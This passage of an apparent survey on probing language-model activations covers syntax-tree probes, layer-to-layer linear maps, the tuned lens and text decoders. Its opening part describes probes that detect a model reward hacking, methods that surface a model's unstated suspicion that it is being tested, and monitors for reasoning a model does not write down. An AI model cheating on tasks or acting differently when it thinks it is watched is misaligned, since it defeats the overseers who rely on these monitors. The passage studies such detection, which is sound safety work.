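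Probes can also target misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on a task. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and says its probes can detect the behaviour in real time at large scale.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, went to the other extreme and used detectors that needed no training. They picked single neurons from the MLP layers of open-weight models, based on what made each neuron fire and what it contributed to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anyone building a monitor has to weigh this lower accuracy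 against the advantage that a single neuron has no fitted weights with which to memorise labels.

### Decoders that write text

The most flexible probes now in use are language models that describe activations in words. An early method, Patchscopes, needs no training. As Barez and colleagues explain, it inserts an activation into a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" at the question mark and lets the model continue the pattern. The model was not trained on such insertions, so the description can be distorted. LatentQA therefore fine-tunes a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers about them. Activation oracles are similar decoders trained on more diverse data.

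The worry that a probe has learned the task applies fully to these decoders, because a language model can do most of the tasks before anyone trains it as a probe. By Pimentel and colleagues' argument, if activations determine the input text, a capable decoder can reconstruct the text and answer the question by reading it. The answer may then be right but reveal nothing about what the original model worked out. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and widespread in existing decoders. One useful comparison is to give a language model the input text alone. If its answers are as good as the decoder's, the decoder's answers are not evidence that the activations contain anything beyond the text.

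*Natural language autoencoders* are meant to work without labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several of Anthropic's Claude models. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$. Another copy, cut off at the layer under study, turns the text back into an activation, $\hat h(z)$. Training reduces the average of $\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2$, and the score is the fraction of variance explained (an $R^2$). Before this training, the researchers fine-tuned both copies on summaries of the text that produced each activation. That alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

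The score shows that the text carries information about the activation, since the reconstructor sees nothing else, but it does not show that the text is true. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or to relate to the activation's meaning. They rely on the initial fine-tuning, and on a penalty for drifting too far during training, to keep it readable. The verbalizer would also score very well if it managed to write out the original input. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the model's own early layers, so it could process that input and arrive at nearly the same activation. The text would then contain the prompt but no description of how the model had interpreted it.

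Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions are often right about the theme but wrong about details, for example naming a particular king when the input mentions only his dynasty. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and then check them by other means.

One way to check a description is to edit it and see whether the model's output changes accordingly. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the scaled difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, "mouse" and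 "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. This is better evidence than the reconstruction score because it shows that the edited part of the text corresponds to a direction that affects the output. However, any vector associated with mice might have had the same effect, whether or not the model had a plan.

Another check concerns whether a model suspects that it is being tested. The descriptions mention this suspicion more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often when the researchers make the tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can detect unstated suspicions. However, a decoder that reconstructed the conversation and judged for itself whether it looked like a test would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing these explanations requires cases in which the model and a careful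 reader interpret the same text differently.

Anthropic uses tools of this kind despite such doubts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the company's interpretability team has turned from fully explaining networks towards safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss more. Translating activations into text has proved tractable, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence.

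## Reading syntax trees with four kinds of map

Hewitt and Liang's dependency probes picked each word's parent separately. A sentence's syntax tree connects all its words, and researchers have looked for that tree in activations with a linear map, a rotation followed by scaling, a kernel, and a map that also uses angles.

### The structural probe

In a dependency tree, a link joins each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "the dog barked", links join "the" to "dog" and "dog" to "barked", so "the" and "barked" are two links apart.

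Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, searched for a single matrix $B$ that turns these tree distances $d_T$ into squared distances between activations, for all pairs of words in all sentences:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(i,j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \Big| ,$$

where $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$.

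Suppose that the three words have the activations

$$h_{\text{the}} = (1, 0, 4), \qquad h_{\text{dog}} = (2, 0, -3), \qquad h_{\text{barked}} = (2, 2, 1),$$

and that $B$ keeps the first coordinate, halves the second and drops the third. The transformed vectors are $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(2,1)$.

| Pair | Links apart | Squared distance before $B$ | Squared distance after $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, dog | 1 | 50 | 1 |
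| dog, barked | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| the, barked | 2 | 14 | 2 |

Hewitt and Manning recovered a tree by taking the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Before $B$ is applied, the third coordinate dominates the distances, so this method wrongly links "the" to "barked". Applying $B$ first gives the correct tree.

The two links in the example meet at a right angle, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between their outer ends is 2. If every link in a tree has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, the squared distance between any two words equals the number of links between them. Unsquared distances can't match the number of links for most trees, because a word with three neighbours would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of them, which is impossible. This is probably part of the reason Hewitt and Manning found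 that squared distances worked better, a question they left open.

They evaluated the probe on the Penn Treebank by the share of true links that the predicted tree contains, ignoring their direction, and by the Spearman correlation between true and predicted distances.

| Representation | Links recovered | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word embeddings, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
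| Average of embeddings, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| Embeddings passed through an untrained ELMo-style layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, lower layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

Almost half of all links join neighbouring words, so a chain that links each word to the next scores 48.9%. The untrained layer is the fairest comparison for ELMo because it has the same capacity without the training. Training raises the score by 17 points.

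Accuracy stopped improving once $B$ had a rank of 64 to 128, although the activations have 768 or 1,024 dimensions. The three models that Hewitt and Manning compared needed about the same rank. A companion probe matched the squared length of each transformed vector to the word's depth, meaning its distance from the root of the tree. It found the root in 90.1% of sentences for layer 16 of BERT-large, compared with 64.4% for the untrained layer.

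Hewitt and Manning expected a deep network to parse more accurately from the same activations. They chose a linear map to test the stricter claim that one distance measure on the whole space encodes how far apart any two words are in the tree.

### A shared rotation and separate scales

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, started from the singular value decomposition $B = UDV^\top$. The rotation $U$ does not change lengths, so it drops out of the distance:

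$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 = \lVert D V^\top (h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 .$$

This leaves a rotation $V^\top$ followed by a scaling vector, the diagonal of $D$. For a single task, this class contains the same distance functions as the structural probe. Both have 524,800 free parameters for BERT-large, not counting the rotation that has no effect.

The class becomes smaller when several tasks share the rotation and each has its own scaling vector. Limisiewicz and Mareček used eight tasks, predicting both distance and depth in four structures: the dependency tree, a tree of word meanings from the WordNet dictionary (in which "dog" comes under "animal"), word order, and random trees. Eight separate probes would have about 4.2 million free parameters, while the joint probe has about 532,000.

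Because the tasks share a rotation, their scaling vectors can be compared. Coordinate 12 after the rotation is the same direction in the activations for every task, and each task's twelfth scale shows how much that task uses it. Separate probes would have different rotations, so their twelfth coordinates would be unrelated. If the tasks also shared the scaling vector, the probe would not show which directions each task uses.

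Training pushed most scales almost to zero, so it was easy to count the directions each task used. In layer 16 of BERT-large, dependency distance used 126 of the 1,024 directions and WordNet distance used 131, with none in common. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 16. Dependency distance and word order shared 23 directions, which Limisiewicz and Mareček attribute to a word's position often helping to predict its links. The separation between syntax and word meaning was weaker in the first layer and almost gone in the last.

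These directions are perpendicular, but activations along them can still be correlated, so the result does not show that syntax and meaning are independent in BERT. Limisiewicz and Mareček do not claim that it does.

The joint probe was slightly less accurate. The original structural probe recovered 82.3% of links and the orthogonal probe trained on a single task recovered 82.5%, compared with 80.9% when distance and depth were trained together and 79.0% when all eight tasks were. The probe needed the rotation, because a scaling vector alone, which is a diagonal map, reached a correlation of only 0.51 with dependency distances, compared with 0.84 when a rotation came first. BERT's original coordinates therefore line up poorly with syntax.

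The orthogonal probes also memorised less. A structural probe trained on the depths of words in random trees reached a correlation of 0.21 with those depths, while an orthogonal probe trained on the same single task reached 0.14. Since the two classes contain the same functions, this difference must come from the training procedure. The joint probe, whose function class is more restricted, reached 0.11.

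With an added penalty on the scales, a single direction was enough for a correlation of 0.82 with dependency depth, compared with 0.86 for 137 directions. Information about dependency distance was more spread out, and the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.75 when the penalty left only 14 directions.

### A kernel in place of the linear distance

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, questioned why syntax should be linearly encoded at all. They kept the matrix $B$ but measured distance with a kernel $k$ applied to the transformed vectors $x = Bh_i$ and $y = Bh_j$:

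$$d^2(x,y) = k(x,x) - 2k(x,y) + k(y,y).$$

The dot product gives back the linear probe. The Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function (RBF), gives

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In each case the entries of $B$ are the parameters that training has to find, so the linear and kernel probes have equally many.

Probes with the same number of parameters can differ in expressiveness. If each activation is a single number, then so is $B$. With $B = 1$, the polynomial kernel $k(x,y) = (xy)^2$ gives a squared distance of $(x^2-y^2)^2$. The points −1 and 1 are then at distance 0 from each other, and both are at distance 1 from 0. A linear map that sends −1 and 1 to the same point must also send 0 there, so no linear map can produce these distances.

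White and colleagues tested their probes on the final layer of multilingual BERT. The RBF kernel recovered more links in all six languages, and each gain was statistically significant.

| Language | Links, linear | Links, RBF | Correlation, linear | Correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4% | 61.0% | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0% | 62.8% | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9% | 63.1% | 0.756 | 0.738 |
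| Korean | 68.6% | 71.9% | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5% | 57.0% | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9% | 61.7% | 0.678 | 0.684 |

A polynomial kernel recovered more links than the linear probe only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel did worse in every language. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. They suggest the RBF kernel works well because it resembles attention, which weights words by the exponential of a dot product. For vectors of length 1, $\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2 - 2x^\top y$, so the RBF kernel is also proportional to the exponential of a dot product.

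The conclusion about nonlinear encoding does not follow from these scores. The RBF distance always rises with $\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$, so it ranks the pairs of words exactly as a linear probe with the same $B$ does. Both scores depend only on this ranking, so that linear probe would recover the same links and have the same correlation.

The gain must come from training, which found a better $B$ with the RBF distance than with the linear one. White and colleagues themselves point to a likely reason. The RBF distance levels off for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on close pairs, which matter most for the links. The correlation counts distant pairs too, and it fell in three of the six languages. (A polynomial kernel can change the ranking, so this objection does not apply to it.)

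Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce these probes because they found the description of the distance unclear. They built a different version, which applies the nonlinear function to each word's transformed vector before measuring distance. At the last layer, their RBF probe recovered 69.7% of links for BERT, compared with 66.7% for a linear probe. The gap was smaller for BERT-large, at 60.8% compared with 60.1%.

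### Adding the type and direction of each link

Distances show that "cat" and "chases" have a link, but not whether the cat is chasing or being chased. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, added this information with a *polar probe*. It is still a linear map, but training also uses the angles between links. If $s$ and $s'$ are the differences between the activations of two linked pairs, the extra loss is the average of

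$$\big(\cos(Bs, Bs') - \mathbb 1[\text{same type}]\big)^2 ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise. Subject links should therefore all point one way, and object links should point in a perpendicular direction. To label a new link, the researchers find the type whose average direction is closest to the link's own line. The sign of the cosine then shows which word depends on which.

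At layer 16, the polar probe separated links of the same type from links of different types with an AUROC of 0.95. The structural probe reached 0.74, below the 0.80 of the raw activations, so fitting distances alone had discarded information about type. A polar probe on an untrained model scored 0.50, which is chance level. On trained models, the polar probe found the right link with the right type and direction for 62.9% of words in Llama-2-7B, 60.6% in Mistral-7B and 70.2% in BERT-large. Its accuracy peaked at around 128 dimensions, about the same number as for the structural probe.

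The two training goals conflict in most sentences longer than a few words. Exact tree distances require every link to be perpendicular to every other link, while the polar loss pushes links of the same type to be parallel. In "the dog chased the cat", the path between the two instances of "the" has four links. It crosses one determiner link forwards and the other backwards, so if the two determiner links are parallel and equally long, they cancel, and the squared distance is 2 instead of 4. The minimum spanning tree can still be correct because it depends mainly on short distances, which may be why the polar probe recovered about as many links as the structural probe.

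### Nonsense words, distant words and misleading nouns

All these probes train on ordinary sentences, where the meanings of words help predict the grammar. A reader who sees "dog", "bone" and "chewed" in a sentence can guess the subject without any syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such clues by replacing words in test sentences with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". Each invented word had an ending that fit its part of speech, so every sentence kept its original tree.

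They tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with two probes trained on normal text. One was the structural probe, and the other learned the same kind of distance function but was trained to produce the correct tree instead of correct distances. The tree-trained probe recovered on average 15.4 percentage points fewer links on the nonsense sentences than on normal ones. For BERT, it was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined static word vectors with word positions.

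The structural probe lost more of its advantage. One baseline ignores the words and predicts the links that are most common in sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline in distance correlation shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a baseline that links each word to the next.

The probes evidently use meaning as well as grammar, but the drop does not show how much syntax the models encode. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that the probes never saw nonsense words in training, and the two researchers had too few invented words to train new probes. The language models had not seen these words either, and may simply process them badly. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models performed better on hierarchical grammars than on grammars based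 on linear word order. With nonsense words, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested when structural and polar probes fail. They used layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large, with natural text and 80,000 constructed sentences. The distance between linked words in the sentence mattered most. Adding adverbs between subject and verb, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves", cut accuracy on their link by about 40 percentage points once the two words were three positions apart. Links deep in the tree were also difficult. At a depth of 10, the probes did about as well as raw activations alone.

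A single misleading noun often caused an error. In "the mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link "moves" to "cat", and wrong trees outnumbered correct ones. The probe did worse when both nouns were singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong ending. People make similar agreement errors, but rarely in sentences this simple.

The predictability of a word had little effect on the probes' accuracy, but the Jabberwocky results suggest that they don't cope well with nonsense. The two tests remove different clues, since an unexpected real word still has a familiar meaning and part of speech.

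Overall, the probes were still much more accurate than raw activations or a baseline that links nearby words. The researchers suggest several causes for the failures: most links in the training text join adjacent words, the models may encode syntax nonlinearly, and the models may not represent every tree correctly. Retraining the same probe on sentences with more links between distant words would test the first explanation.

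A probe's errors can also be informative. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, fitted structural probes of rank 64 to 13 language models and compared questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The subject and verb of the inner clause are one link apart in all three kinds of sentence, so any systematic difference in predicted distance belongs to the remainder. In all 13 models and at most layers, the predicted distance was longer in the "expect" sentences than in the "see" sentences, and shorter in the "think" sentences. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance, given the probes' bias towards nearby words. That bias cannot explain the shorter distance in the "think" sentences, because the subject and verb are adjacent in both "he ate" and "him eat".

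Chen and Chin then replaced the activation of the main verb with one from another type of sentence, without changing any words. The distance between the inner subject and verb changed as predicted in both directions in 10 of the 13 models. They relate the pattern to a theory by Noam Chomsky in which some clauses form closed units, but present this as only one possible explanation.

These results don't show that a model which scores well on the probes also handles grammar well. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared probe scores with grammatical ability across 32 models. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences in which a model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. The structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy and the orthogonal probe's score 3.5%, and neither result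 was statistically significant. With 32 models, the study could have missed a modest relation. But in harder sets of sentences, they also checked whether the probe found the link between words that determined which sentence was correct. The probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only 40% to 60% of cases.

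## Approximating one layer's step to the next

The syntax probes depended on sentences that linguists had parsed, but a map from one layer's activations to the next layer's needs no labels, because running the network produces the targets. Ideally, the fitted map would describe the simple part of what a layer does to a token, and the map's error would contain the rest. But a transformer layer passes most of its input on unchanged, so a function class that contains the identity map can score well just by copying the input.

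### A linearity score of 0.99

The claim that language models are nearly linear from layer to layer comes from Razzhigaev and colleagues, who tested models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. They collected the centred activations of many tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix $X$, and those at the next layer as the rows of $Y$. After dividing each matrix by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to get $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, they computed

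$$\text{score} = 1 - \min_{A} \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y \rVert_F^2 .$$

This is Procrustes similarity with an arbitrary matrix in place of the rotation. The scores were about 0.99 but were much lower for the layers' additions alone.

A short calculation explains the drop. Let $u = h' - h$ be what the layer adds to a token's activation. For any matrix $A$,

$$h' - Ah = u - (A - I)h .$$

As $A$ runs through all matrices, so does $A - I$. The best linear fit to the next activation therefore leaves exactly the same remainder as the best linear fit to the addition. Only the yardstick differs:

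$$1 - R^2_{\text{next}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{\operatorname{Var}(h')}\,\big(1 - R^2_{\text{added}}\big),$$

where $\operatorname{Var}$ is the total variance over all coordinates. If the additions have 2% of the variance of the next activation, the score is 0.99 when a linear map explains half of what the layer adds, and still 0.98 when it explains none of it. The class has absorbed the skip connection, and the score says almost nothing about the layer's own computation.

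Unrestricted diagonal maps have the same property, because subtracting the identity from a diagonal map gives another diagonal map. Orthogonal and low-rank maps do not, so for those classes fitting the next activation and fitting the addition are different problems with different remainders.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that the score for the next activation declined during pretraining. Fine-tuning raised the score for the additions in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, by between 0.004 and 0.382, although the smallest gains were within the noise. In another experiment, they trained small models with a penalty that pushed consecutive activations to point in similar directions. The layers' additions became less linear, and the larger model's average on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that the models made up for the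 more similar activations with more nonlinear processing.

*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites the near-linearity claim as a reason to treat each step as approximately linear, and fits a separate linear operator for each topic. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applies the score to two models that process images as well as text, and reports almost perfect linearity with and without the skip connection.

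Neither half of that result is good evidence. They scored 1,563 text tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, and a linear map can fit any targets for that many linearly independent inputs. For the 21,964 image tokens, even random targets would score about 4,096/21,964, or 0.19. The printed formula for the score without the skip connection subtracts $\tilde X$ from $\tilde Y$ but does not rescale the difference, so by the calculation above, this score always equals the one with the skip connection.

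Copying a layer's activations unchanged would also achieve much of the accuracy that a rotation could. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) compared layers of a vision transformer using plain cosine similarity and a measure that ignores rotations. The two measures followed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that activations rotate little or not at all between layers, and attribute this to the skip connections. The best orthogonal map between neighbouring layers is therefore probably close to the identity.

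### Fitting only what a layer adds

*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fitted affine maps to the outputs of MLP layers, taken before the skip connection is added, and scored them on held-out tokens. Across 36 layers in three small models, $R^2$ ranged from 0.22 to 0.996. In GPT-2 it fell abruptly from 0.996 in block 2 (counting from zero) to 0.65 in block 3, and was 0.22 in block 8. The architecture does not explain these differences, since GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have the same width, depth and activation function, yet $R^2$ for block 1 was 0.95 in GPT-2 and 0.45 in Pythia. The pattern across layers barely changed when Whipp replaced Wikipedia text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles.

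Whipp solved the least-squares equations exactly. In block 1 of GPT-2, gradient descent reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps and needed about 50,000 to approach the exact answer of 0.95. Descent is very slow here because the inputs vary about 30 million times as much along some directions as along others. A researcher who stopped early would have wrongly concluded from the poor fit that the layer was nonlinear.

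A high exact score can mislead too, because $R^2$ weights each output coordinate by its variance. In block 2 of GPT-2, where the total was 0.996, the median coordinate had an $R^2$ of only 0.16, and a rank-1 map reached 90% of the total score. Whipp also put the fitted maps into the models and measured the rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token.

| MLP layer | $R^2$ | $R^2$ of the median coordinate | Rank needed for 90% of $R^2$ | Rise in perplexity |
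|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160M, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 | 52 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 | 76 |

The llama map explains 96% of the variance, but inserting it nearly triples the model's perplexity, from 41 to 117. Inserting the GPT-2 map for block 0 does little harm, even though it fits much worse. The share of variance a map leaves unexplained evidently doesn't reliably predict how much the model's performance depends on the unexplained part.

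To investigate what the remainder contains, Whipp added 16 products of weighted sums of the input to the fit. They raised $R^2$ by less than 0.01 in the median layer and by 0.13 at most, and they helped no more in layers with large remainders than in layers with small ones. A few simple products therefore don't account for most of the nonlinear part, although a larger set of products or another class of nonlinear functions might.

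In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) fitted what each whole block adds, including attention. In Mistral 7B, $R^2$ rose from 0.17 in the first block to 0.58 in the middle and 0.93 in the last. In GPT-2 it was about 0.95 in every block, which seems hard to reconcile with the low values Whipp found for the MLPs alone. The two studies fitted different targets, however, and Salfati describes the linearity as holding on the data used for fitting, so scores on new tokens could be lower. A few high-variance directions may also dominate GPT-2's scores.

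Replacing several layers at once is a harder test. When Salfati replaced Mistral's last block with a linear map, perplexity rose by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks in succession raised it by 151, because the errors accumulated and each replacement changed the next map's inputs. A map fitted to a layer describes it only for the activations that the rest of the original network produces. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) linearised twelve middle-layer MLPs one at a time, but fine-tuned the other layers after each replacement. This tests whether a model can do without the nonlinear steps, but doesn't show that the original layers were nearly linear, because the fine-tuned layers can compensate for the replaced ones.

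Even a well-fitting matrix may not describe how a layer responds to a small change in its input. Suppose $h$ is always +1 or −1 and a layer computes $h^3$. A line of slope 1 fits perfectly, but the function's slope at both points is 3. The best linear predictor and the average slope are the same when the inputs are Gaussian, by Stein's lemma, but real activations are not Gaussian. For what a layer adds to its input, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) found a cosine similarity between the best linear predictor and the average slope of 0.44 on real activations and 0.98 on Gaussian ones with the same mean and covariance.

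Nonlinear classes can be hard to compare with linear ones. In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) fitted linear and kernel-based maps to four models, using activations from before the skip connection, and found smaller relative remainders with the kernel. But they applied the kernel's features to the targets as well as the inputs, so the two remainders are errors in predicting different things. The smaller one therefore doesn't show that the kernel map predicts the next activation better.

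### Skipping to the output with the tuned lens

Fitting a map from a layer to the model's final output instead avoids the question of how to weight coordinates. The forerunner of this method is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to an activation from the middle of the model as if the remaining layers added nothing, so its function class in effect contains only the identity.

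Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed that this often fails. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By comparison, the average predictions of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

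The *tuned lens* adds an affine map for each layer,

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell),$$

and trains $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence from the model's own final probabilities. Training starts from the identity map. The offset corrects for layers whose additions are not zero on average, and the matrix corrects for changes in how successive layers represent the same information. The resulting predictions had lower perplexity in every model tested, and much less bias towards particular tokens.

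A lens trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest drop in performance, and the drop was smaller where the covariances of the two layers were more similar (Spearman correlation −0.78). Lenses also carried over to fine-tuned versions of a model. Belrose and colleagues then looked for directions that strongly influenced the lens's predictions and removed them from the model's activations. These directions tended to disproportionately influence the model's own output too.

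That experiment is important because a good prediction from a lens does not show that the model has already made the prediction at that layer. In Pythia-12B each matrix $A_\ell$ has about 26 million entries, and it may do in one step some of the computation that the model does in later layers. Belrose and colleagues argue that training the lens to match the model's output, rather than the correct next token, does not reward it for learning more than the model has learned. This training does reward the lens for anticipating what later layers will compute. The removal experiment shows that the lens and the model depend on some of the same directions, but not that the prediction exists before the later layers run.

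The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it also needs that output to be meaningful. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the image tokens of models that combine a language model with an image encoder. In one model, 7.1% of these tokens were interpretable with the logit lens, 8.9% with the tuned lens, and 62.3% with the paper's own method. In the other three, the tuned lens did worse than the logit lens, possibly because such models do not have to predict a next word at an image token, so their output there may mean little.

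### Yoo's local maps

Razzhigaev's group fitted one matrix for all the tokens at a layer, whereas Yoo fitted a separate map around each token and studied the remainder as closely as the fit. Yoo tested seven models: DistilGPT2, four Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and two Mamba models, which carry information between tokens in a running state instead of using attention.

For each tested activation, Yoo finds the 64 stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to it, fits a map from those 64 to their next-layer activations, and applies that map to the tested activation. The map classes are diagonal maps with non-negative entries, orthogonal maps, maps of rank 4 to 64, and small MLPs. Because the fitted map changes from token to token, the procedure is nonlinear even when every local map is linear. A variant blends the maps of nearby tokens to make the result smoother.

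Diagonal maps did well in DistilGPT2, while the Pythia models benefited from low-rank maps. To study the geometry, Yoo compares three vectors for each token:

$$\Delta_{\text{full}} = h' - h, \qquad \Delta_{\text{tok}} = T(h) - h, \qquad r = h' - T(h).$$

The full step $\Delta_{\text{full}}$ pointed in almost the same direction as the fitted step $\Delta_{\text{tok}}$, with a cosine close to 1. The remainder $r$ was often more than 60 degrees away from the fitted step, and much less of its squared length lay along the leading output directions of the local map. Yoo concludes that the remainder is a geometrically distinct component, not just a small correction.

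The other main result relates a token's relative error to the KL divergence in the output when $T(h)$ replaces the true activation. The next table gives Yoo's Spearman correlations between the two for rank-64 maps, averaged over layers.

| Model | Correlation of error with output change |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.906 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.883 |
| Mamba-370M | 0.865 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.837 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.804 |
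| Mamba-130M | 0.605 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.321 |

The paper's abstract mentions values of up to about 0.95 in larger models. The smallest Pythia model has the highest average, so a value of 0.95 could only come from a single layer or another setting. The values do not rise with size across the Pythia models. Yoo takes the correlations as a sign that the computation most important to the output is concentrated in the remainder.

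Yoo's comparison of local linear maps with small MLPs complicates this. Yoo divides the cases into three groups by size of error. The overall figures match the averages of the three groups' figures, so the groups are probably about equal in size.

| Error group | Relative error: linear | Relative error: MLP | KL: linear | KL: MLP | Correlation: linear | Correlation: MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
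| Low | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.00061 | 0.00130 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Middle | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.00273 | 0.00188 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.00750 | 0.00253 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Overall | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.00363 | 0.00191 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

With linear maps, the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.06 as the errors grow, while the MLP's never drops below 0.53. Some decline is normal because each group covers a narrower range of errors than the whole. Still, where the linear maps' errors are largest, their size barely predicts their effect on the output.

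Several features of the method could by themselves produce much of the pattern in these results. Yoo discusses only one of them, the remainder's dependence on the function class.

### The remainder of a layer that does nothing

All these models have at least 512 coordinates per activation, so 64 neighbours do not determine a linear map. Infinitely many matrices fit them exactly, and standard software returns the one with the smallest entries in total. If the columns of $H$ are the neighbours and those of $H'$ their next activations, this matrix is

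$$A = H' H^{+},$$

where $H^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $H$. As noted earlier, its rank is at most 64 in any case, so the only effective restriction behind the correlations above is the number of neighbours.

Now suppose that the layer copies its input, so that $H' = H$. Then $A = HH^+ = P$, which is the projection onto the space that the neighbours span. For the tested token, the remainder is

$$r = h - Ph .$$

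The remainder $h - Ph$ is the part of the token's activation that lies outside the span of its neighbours, and it is not zero even though the layer left the activation unchanged. If the span contains 83% of the activation's squared length, the relative error is $\sqrt{0.17}$, or 0.41, which is the overall figure for linear maps in the table. A layer that multiplied every activation by the same matrix $B$ would also leave a remainder, $B(h - Ph)$, even though a single linear map describes that layer perfectly.

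A large remainder may thus mean only that a token is unusual compared with the stored ones. Yoo found in Pythia-70M that the error fell as the rank increased, and inferred that the main tokenwise structure is low-dimensional. A copying layer would show the same fall, because a higher rank preserves more of the neighbours' span. Orthogonal maps have the same problem, because the 64 examples don't determine how any direction outside their span rotates. Diagonal maps are safer, because each coordinate has only one unknown and 64 examples to estimate it from.

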